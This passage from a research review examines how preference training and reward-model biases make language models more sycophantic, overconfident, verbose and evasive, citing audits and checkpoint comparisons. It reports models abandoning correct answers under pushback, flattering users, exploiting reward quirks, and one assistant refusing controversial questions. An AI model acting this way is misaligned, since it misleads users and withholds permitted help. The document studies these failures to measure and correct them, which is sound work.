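The three reward models don't reward agreement in general. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer.

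Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the winning answers, so this result partly follows from the design. But they measured the gap on answers that one model had written on instruction, and it still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in answers that another model wrote with no such instruction.

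They also compared a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with a version trained with PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is only one pair of models, and the reward used in that training may have had a different bias from the three in the audit. Even with the same reward, sycophancy could rise overall if it was already rare on the correction-favoring prompts, because it would have little room to fall there.

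The 30–40% figure is somewhat uncertain. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and the reward models may have scored an encouraging or assertive tone rather than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. One prompt also asks for the model's favorite color, which has no correct answer, and one prompt template has the user suggest the right answer. If such prompts counted toward the total, part of the measured lean would be harmless.

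Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers may reward agreement with a mistake because agreeing can seem kinder or because they share the mistake. They cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

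### Which biases persist in newer reward models

Developers now curate their training data to remove some known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this has worked. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used grade-school math problems, where a correct answer can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each reward model scored a wrong answer averaging 184 words against a correct one averaging 171 words in its short form and 477 in its long form. Lengthening the correct answer shouldn't change how often it scores higher. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored it higher when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite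 bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers attribute this to efforts to remove the earlier bias toward long answers.

The four Skywork-trained models in the earlier audit favored padding, so the direction of a length bias can differ between reward models only about a year apart. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ. Still, a developer who assumed the older bias and added a length penalty could make some of the newer models worse.

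Reward models still favor sycophantic answers. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model only on questions it answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance of the answer can't explain later errors. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases, but even a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. That model also sided with the user in 99.6% of cases where the suggestion was right, so it would score very well on a test that used only correct suggestions.

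The audit also found two less familiar biases. The reward models' choices depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. Their scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. A policy could therefore drift toward another model's style without showing any of the traits its developers were counting.

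### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases without retraining the reward model, which converts a text into a list of internal numbers and computes the score from them. They averaged these numbers for texts that show a trait, such as verbose correct answers, and subtracted the average for matching texts that don't, which gave a direction associated with the trait. They then removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score, which should make the score less sensitive to the trait.

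This worked for length. On the math problems, it reduced both the DeBERTa model's preference for long answers and the newer models' penalty on them. The researchers also tested it in best-of-N, with 64 candidate answers for each of 512 open-ended prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Among candidate answers to math problems, the correlation almost disappeared, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

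Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues accept losses of less than five percentage points, about the spread among the top five reward models on that test. That margin is generous, but the measured loss of 0.8 points was well inside it.

The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues infer that the reward models' representation of agreement overlaps with useful information about quality. This makes sense, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right, whereas an answer's length can change without affecting whether it is correct.

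### Vague answers and admitted doubt

Hedging covers at least two habits, expressing doubt and being vague, which these audits measure separately. If a user asks for the capital of Mauritania, a model might respond, "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott," which expresses doubt but makes a specific claim. Or it might respond, "The capital is an important center of government and trade," which expresses no doubt and doesn't answer the question.

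Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that labelers in human preference datasets were biased against answers that express uncertainty. After also examining pretrained, fine-tuned and reward models, they identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfident language.

The deployed models in their study, accessed in 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. When the prompt was a plain question, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Across prompts designed to draw out such expressions or step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

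An experiment with 25 people suggests why labelers might penalize doubt. They saw hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that expressed certainty, and on nearly the same share of plain statements. When the reply expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Looking it up is sensible, but a labeler judging which answer is more useful may choose the confident one for the same reason, whether or not it is correct.

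The five recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have the same bias against expressed doubt. Some penalty is reasonable when the answer is correct, since a correct answer is more useful when stated directly. But a wrong answer should score higher when it admits doubt, and all five models scored the direct version higher. Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

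The correction reduced this bias in every model. Afterwards, a model that had ranked the plain answers correctly still preferred a direct statement, while one that had ranked them wrongly preferred the doubtful version. The correction was harder to adjust when the answers were labeled low, medium or high confidence. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B because it also removed useful information.

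The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, on the other hand, favored vague answers. These results don't conflict, since an answer can be both vague and confident. If a policy learns both preferences, it will admit doubt less often and make fewer specific claims. A single hedging score that combined admissions of doubt with vagueness could stay the same, because one would fall as the other rose.

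The two biases would also need different remedies. People share the reward models' bias against answers that express doubt, so collecting more of the same human labels would reinforce it. The human judges rejected vague answers, which suggests that better human labels could reduce the reward models' bias toward vagueness. But those judges were the researchers themselves, answering questions in their own field. Labelers who don't know a subject may find a broad answer more impressive than a specific one.

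### From a biased score to a biased policy

None of these researchers trained a policy on the reward models they audited, so their measurements do not show whether a policy would exploit the biases. The outcome also depends on how often the reference model shows the trait and how much its answers differ in other rewarded qualities, and pairs of rewritten answers do not measure either of these. Fein and colleagues add that the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method may affect how far a bias spreads.

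Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing a model's outputs for a pattern that stressed labelers might have rewarded. The audit would use 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each. A program would measure, for example, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation comes before any advice. If labelers' stress had shaped the training data, these measures should be high for distressed users and near normal for neutral questions. A general push toward warmth should raise them for all four kinds of prompt.

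The paper, dated September 30, 2026, proposes a framework and describes a pilot on three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, but reports no results. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, but could not show that stress caused any pattern it found. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in that model's preference training, so even a clear change at that stage would not be evidence about the state of human labelers. Testing whether stress is the cause would require controlled experiments on labeling under stress, or records of individual labelers and their working conditions, which companies rarely release.

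## Models before and after preference training

The audits found rewards that favor certain traits, and the theory predicts that those traits will become more common with training. Researchers can check this by testing the same model at several points in its training. Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on sycophancy as mostly observational, because it rarely separates the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. The results are also mixed, partly because "sycophancy" and "hedging" each cover several behaviors that don't increase or decrease together.

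### Claude 2 and its reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed sycophancy from human labels to a finished assistant. They had access to the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, and to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from its reinforcement learning. They began with four tests on five assistants of the time:

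- **Feedback.** The user asks for comments on a text and says they like or dislike it. The assistants' comments became more positive or more negative to match.
- **Giving way.** The user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Answers.** The user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2).
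- **Mimicry.** The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether people reward such behavior, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on all 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

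Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of people's choices when the other features were held fixed. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24, close to the gap in the worked example, where strong optimization made agreement very common.

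The reward model's actual effect varied with the type of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to select the best of N answers, with N from 1 to 32. As N rose, feedback sycophancy increased, while answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. When they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring, the new scores consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original scores did. Without that request, the reward model therefore sometimes scored sycophantic answers higher than truthful ones, even on tests where selecting with it reduced sycophancy overall.

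During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased, but answer sycophancy did not. Mimicry had fallen under best-of-N with the same reward model, so the reward alone did not determine the direction of the change. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, and the covariance theorem depends on both. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

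In a final experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correction 95% of the time, but this comparison favored agreement because the corrections gave no explanation and each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

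Human judges also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The judges could not look anything up. When they chose an answer that agreed with the mistake, they probably found it convincing, since the mistake was someone else's and the agreement could not have flattered them.

### Agreement before any RLHF

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Perez and colleagues, is often cited for the claim that RLHF causes sycophancy. But nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that it found large models already agreed with the user's stated opinion before any RLHF, and that RLHF changed this very little. Agreement did increase sharply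 with model size.

The test opens with a short biography in which the user states a view, then asks the model to pick one of two answers. The blogger nostalgebraist found the result odd for a base model (a pretrained model with no later training) because nothing in the prompt indicates that this assistant agrees with people.

To check, nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's models. Each question had two options, so 50% means no tendency to agree with the user. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, and Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. The earlier text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI trained both with the same method, a form of supervised fine-tuning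 that draws on human ratings.

Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict with Perez and colleagues. One of that paper's authors said the paper counted how often the agreeing answer was more probable, whereas nostalgebraist averaged the probabilities. Recalculating the paper's way made little difference. Another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently, but using the original ending moved davinci only to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. A third suspected that Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but called the result "pretty odd" after seeing Perez's reply to that question.

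The conflict therefore remains, and it may reflect real differences in the companies' pretraining data. The results do show that this kind of agreement can arise without RLHF and that pretraining doesn't always produce it.

### Stage by stage in open models

Some developers now release a checkpoint after every stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models with such checkpoints on three kinds of sycophancy. The pushback test uses math and medical questions and measures how often a model abandons a correct answer during four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. The social test measures how often advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table gives the scores in percent.

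| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
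| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. The average change over all nine was +0.3 points. On the social test, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3 on the opinion test, the largest increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

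Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, because the fine-tuned models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. That ratio understates some changes. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3 moved from 84.8% to 92.0%. This cut its disagreements nearly in half and doubled its odds of agreeing, a change that would take a model from 20% to 34%.

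Yao and colleagues explain part of the mixed record by separating a suggestion's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. A suggestion's push is how much it shrinks this lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong answer that a user later suggests 20%, a lead of 1.1. After further training, the probabilities are 96% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. The same push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the trained model's.

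Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. Yao and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints on questions where the checkpoints had similar leads, and found two behaviors that developed differently during training.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this type for each pair of base and released models on four datasets, and the effect had the same direction in both models in 196 of 200 cases.

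The second behavior is abandoning an answer when the user objects. When the user gave no reason or alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base did at the same lead. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held correct answers and 6 to 52% of the most firmly held fifth. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and added to it in OLMo 2.

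This distinction reconciles much of the older work, since Perez and colleagues measured deference within the prompt. It doesn't explain why the base models in the table dropped so many correct answers when challenged. The rebuttals included justifications and citations, which might be reasonable grounds for changing an answer. Base models are also unstable in conversation and may change an answer for no particular reason.

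Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured that instability. They gave a model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and compared its second verdict after an opposing opinion with its second verdict after a neutral remark. Near the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of the prewritten verdicts after the neutral remark alone. After subtracting such reversals, Huang and Cai still found, across 741 checkpoints from 30 model histories, that yielding to the user usually appeared before fine-tuning. The extra chance of a reversal after an opposing opinion typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the release, rising in some models and falling in others.

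The questions a model yields on change more than the averages show. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions a released model yields on, after accounting for how those checkpoints behaved without pressure. In a set of models that share a base with others, using the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85 to 98%, partly because it is the closest to the release. Still, average yielding can stay flat while yielding rises on some prompts and falls on others, as the theory predicts when the reward gap changes sign from prompt to prompt.

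Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) made a fourth comparison in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using factual questions that every model they tested could answer. The share of correct answers that OLMo 3 7B abandoned after a single objection rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. Tülu 3's share fell slightly. Three research groups using different tests have therefore found that preference training made Tülu 3 somewhat less likely to give way and an OLMo model more likely to do so.

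The size of the effect differs between the two studies. For OLMo 3, the odds of giving way rise by a factor of 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' figures and 1.15 in Yang and colleagues' figures. The studies used different questions, kinds of pressure and grading, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### A baseline that has already learned from chatbots

Preference training may be a source of a model's sycophancy even when it changes the model's behavior only slightly. Text collected from the web since about 2023 includes many ChatGPT conversations. If RLHF made early chatbots sycophantic, a new base model can learn the behavior by predicting their replies, and will reproduce it when a prompt presents it as a chatbot. Preference training then starts from a high rate of agreement and can raise it only a little. In the worked example with a 55% preference, β = 5 raises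 agreement from 20% to 41%, but the same β raises it from 92% to only 97%.

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on the effects of preference training more directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' leading models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data for the three models they tested. The other companies' models had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in the table's fine-tuning column may come from that training.

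In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored datasets on a measure of sycophancy derived from how a model's activations differ when it picks the agreeing option instead of the other one. The Stanford Human Preferences data, which consists of answers people wrote on Reddit, scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data of all three models. This result is expected under the argument, but also under other explanations. Texts that score high tend to contain words such as "glad" and "fun" and the names of individuals, so the measure may partly reflect warmth.

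Huang and Cai's results show that a model labeled a "base model" may already be prone to yielding to opposing opinions. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of yielding to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction data entered the later part of pretraining. Such data doesn't always have this effect. The pretraining data of Apertus 8B also included instruction-style text, but the model's yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

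The argument also cannot explain the oldest results, because the models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 predate any large body of ChatGPT text, and Claude 2's training data, which ended in early 2023, probably contained little of it. For models trained since then, comparing adjacent checkpoints measures what one developer's preference training added, which may be much less than preference training has contributed overall.

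### Evasion, stated confidence and disclaimers

*Constitutional AI* (2022), the best-known report of rising evasiveness, states that Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

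This looks like amplification, along with the spread to other prompts that the idealized theory leaves out. But the explanation comes from the developers, who did not report evasion rates from before and after training. Yang and colleagues partly measured evasion in newer models, using a social test that includes the share of advice that avoids direct guidance. That share rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models, and preference training changed it modestly at most. The evidence that preference training increases evasion therefore comes mainly from one early assistant, whose labelers had rewarded evasive answers.

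The evidence suggests that models express less uncertainty after preference training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a version further trained with PPO, and a fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B with a version further trained with DPO. The fine-tuned models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

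Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one answer and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, even when labelers had rejected the answer. Numerical ratings are rare in reward models' training data, so the models had probably generalized from confident wording. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that labelers disliked expressed doubt.

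To correct the bias, they fine-tuned the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems, PPO with the corrected reward model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Adding the confidence prompts to PPO without correcting the reward model worked less well. The reward model's bias was therefore a cause of the overconfidence in these experiments.

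They also tested a version that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − average recent reward) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 for an answer that scores one point above the recent average and subtracts 0.8 for an answer one point below it. Both methods improved calibration.

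These models stated their confidence because the prompt asked for it, so the results don't show how often they would express doubt unprompted. Yao and colleagues also found overconfidence when they measured answer probabilities instead of stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

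None of these comparisons measures how often models add disclaimers, such as a reminder to consult a doctor, so it is still unclear whether preference training makes disclaimers more common. The results for evasion and confidence don't answer this question, because a model can add a stock warning to an answer that it states with complete confidence.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Word choices are easier to count than instances of sycophancy or hedging. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether learning from human feedback explains why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the released Instruct model, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020.

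The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, an increase of more than 8,000%. The percentage is imprecise because the base model used the word only about once in total, but the Instruct model used it more than 100 times, so the increase is real. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, and it also used 813 of them more than the original human authors did.

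Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts, and for 30 abstracts they paired a version containing many of these words with one of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia, where companies often hire labelers. After they removed careless responses, 4,039 judgments remained, and 52.4% of them favored the version with more of the overused words.

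This supports the first step of the explanation, a slight preference that could easily go unnoticed. It isn't evidence about "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward had removed versions containing the most notorious words in case readers recognized them as a sign of AI writing.

The preference is also too weak to explain the largest increases without strong optimization. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, which in the experiment came from a set of words together. Even if "nuanced" alone produced that gap, an 86-fold increase would require a β of about 46, compared with 25 in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs. Either Llama's labelers had stronger preferences, or something besides preference training contributed.

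### What else changes between checkpoints

Juzek and Ward acknowledge that Llama's base and Instruct versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning, training to use software tools, and safety training. They consider feedback the most plausible cause because nobody had linked the other steps to overused words. Yang and colleagues' results weaken that reasoning, since supervised fine-tuning changed their models' social sycophancy far more than preference training did.

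Even between the checkpoints immediately before and after preference training, the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, and the training method all change. Yang and colleagues stress that their models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and that the average level of sycophancy was similar in both stages. For DPO, the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than that average. Yang and colleagues also measured this difference, and the preferred answers scored higher on sycophancy for all three models.

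The name "preference training" is misleading for the stage where OLMo 3's rise occurred, because the developers labeled nearly half of the preference data without asking anyone to judge the answers. They marked every answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and every answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, assuming the larger model writes better answers. The larger model is also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way when a user objects. In the full dataset of about 260,000 conversations, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrects a fact, and the preferred answer doesn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them.

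Blank and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned checkpoint on this part of the data, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The first model abandoned 35% of its correct answers under pressure, and the second abandoned 0.6%. Preference training increased sycophancy here, but not because labelers preferred agreement.

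## Training experiments that change one part at a time

Researchers train models themselves, changing one part while keeping the rest fixed, to find out which of the many differences between two checkpoints makes a trait more common. If answers grow longer with one set of labels but not with another under the same algorithm, the labels are responsible. The algorithm also matters if answers lengthen by different amounts when two algorithms use the same labels.

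### The same training on three datasets

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues ran a series of experiments on response length that changed the labels, the reward and the optimizer separately. Their policies were all based on Llama-7B, which is now several generations old.

The researchers used three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between two answers. Stack consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each conversation, and the one it wrote when instructed to be, for example, unhelpful counts as rejected. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

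| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Length in the data | Length before PPO | Length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 169 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 236 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 45 | 59 | 94 |

After PPO, the answers on all three datasets were longer than the average answer in the data. On RLCD, they were already longer than that average before PPO, so PPO wasn't just bringing the policy's answers up to the average length in the data.

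The labels favored longer answers least on WebGPT, yet answers grew most there. This is partly because generated answers were capped at 256 tokens, which limited growth on Stack. Answers there averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them reached the cap and would have been longer without it.

Another reason is that the policy learns from the reward model's scores, not directly from the labels. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length among them. It was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT's labels were also the hardest to predict. On new pairs, the reward model matched 61.5% of the labels for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of WebGPT's labels.

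The researchers tracked the reward model's scores for each training pair over several passes through the data to see how a slight bias became a strong correlation. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close. When the scores differed a lot, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when labelers had preferred the shorter one. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which labelers preferred the longer answer, had a disproportionate effect on training.

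### How much of the gain came from length

Reward can rise during PPO because answers get longer or because answers of a given length score better. Singhal and colleagues separated the two with a measure they call non-length reward gain. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges, compared the average reward before and after PPO within each range, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to ranges with more answers.

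On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, which is 2.0% of the total gain. That share was 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Stack's share is higher partly because answers already near the length cap can't gain much from extra length.

The WebGPT figure depends on few comparisons, because most answers after PPO were longer than almost any answer before it. The researchers therefore repeated the training with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share of the gain rose to 15.1%, so most of the gain still came from length, and the total gain fell to 0.20.

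### A reward for length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues removed the learned reward model and rewarded length directly:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models acting as judges then compared the policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model.

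| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Win rate, longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one, possibly because the judges like long answers. To test this, the researchers kept the longest of every eight answers drawn from the fine-tuned model (last column). On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and did no better than ordinary answers, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. So training for length must also have changed something else the judges liked.

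The KL penalty seems important here. Without it, the policy trained for length on RLCD wrote much longer answers, but its win rate fell to 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the policy writes more descriptive answers instead. We would expect something similar from the covariance theorem, since a reward for length also favors whatever traits longer answers tend to have.

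This experiment isolates the optimizer's effect, because the reward no longer depends on any labels. It shows that rewarding one trait with PPO can change several. A higher win rate after RLHF is weak evidence that the reward model learned anything beyond a preference for length, though the experiment doesn't show that labelers care only about length.

### Balanced labels

The most direct way to test the labels' effect is to remove their bias and train again. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every difference in length.

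On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened the answers from an average of 203 tokens to 148, whereas under the original labels it had lengthened them to 257. The shorter answers were also preferred in 57% of comparisons with answers from standard PPO. The algorithm and starting model were the same, so the change in labels reversed PPO's effect on length. The smaller dataset could also have affected the result, but having less data wouldn't obviously make answers both shorter and better.

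Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On WebGPT, the new reward model predicted 52.6% of people's choices, barely better than chance, and the researchers report no PPO result for it. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* suggests why balanced labels can leave a bias in place. For a simplified class of policies, it finds that preference training can pick up an irrelevant trait because preferred answers show more of it on average or because it is correlated with real quality. Balancing removes the difference in averages but not necessarily the correlation with quality. If the more helpful answers in RLCD tend to be longer, a reward model can still learn to treat length as a sign of helpfulness. Hahm and colleagues (2026) report that training can amplify even a trait that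 labelers do not favor when it accompanies better answers.

In a second change to the data, the researchers added pairs that matched a rejected answer with a preferred answer to a different prompt, and labeled the rejected answer as better because it was relevant to the prompt. The reward's correlation with length fell on all three datasets. On WebGPT, answers grew to 139 tokens instead of 230, but on RLCD they grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under the original labels. A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean a weaker push toward length. In the theory, that push depends on how much reward each extra token adds, and the correlation can fall just because other features add more variation to the reward.

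The effect on answer length also depended on what the labels judged. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, longer answers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO did not make answers longer. Short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### The same reward with a different optimizer

Singhal and colleagues also kept the original reward models and changed how PPO used them. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, left out answers above a certain length, or penalized length.

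Tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer length after training on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but made little difference on Stack and none on RLCD. Rescaling the rewards gave average lengths of 128 tokens on WebGPT, 249 on Stack and 82 on RLCD. The length penalty worked on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens, but training with it did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack.

In every run that raised the reward, the answers were still longer than before PPO. The optimizer therefore affected how much the answers grew, while changing the labels could make them shorter. This is good evidence that, in these models, the labels and the reward model determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

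### Length in DPO

Answers can also grow longer without a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on their three datasets with DPO, which doesn't use one, and average length rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than under PPO.

Park and colleagues found that their DPO policies roughly doubled the length of answers on the Anthropic dialogues and Reddit summaries. They trained with three strengths of KL penalty, equivalent to β = 2, 10 and 20, and the answers grew longer as β increased, as the theory predicts.

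They then accounted for length by adding a term inside the σ of the DPO loss:

α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|)

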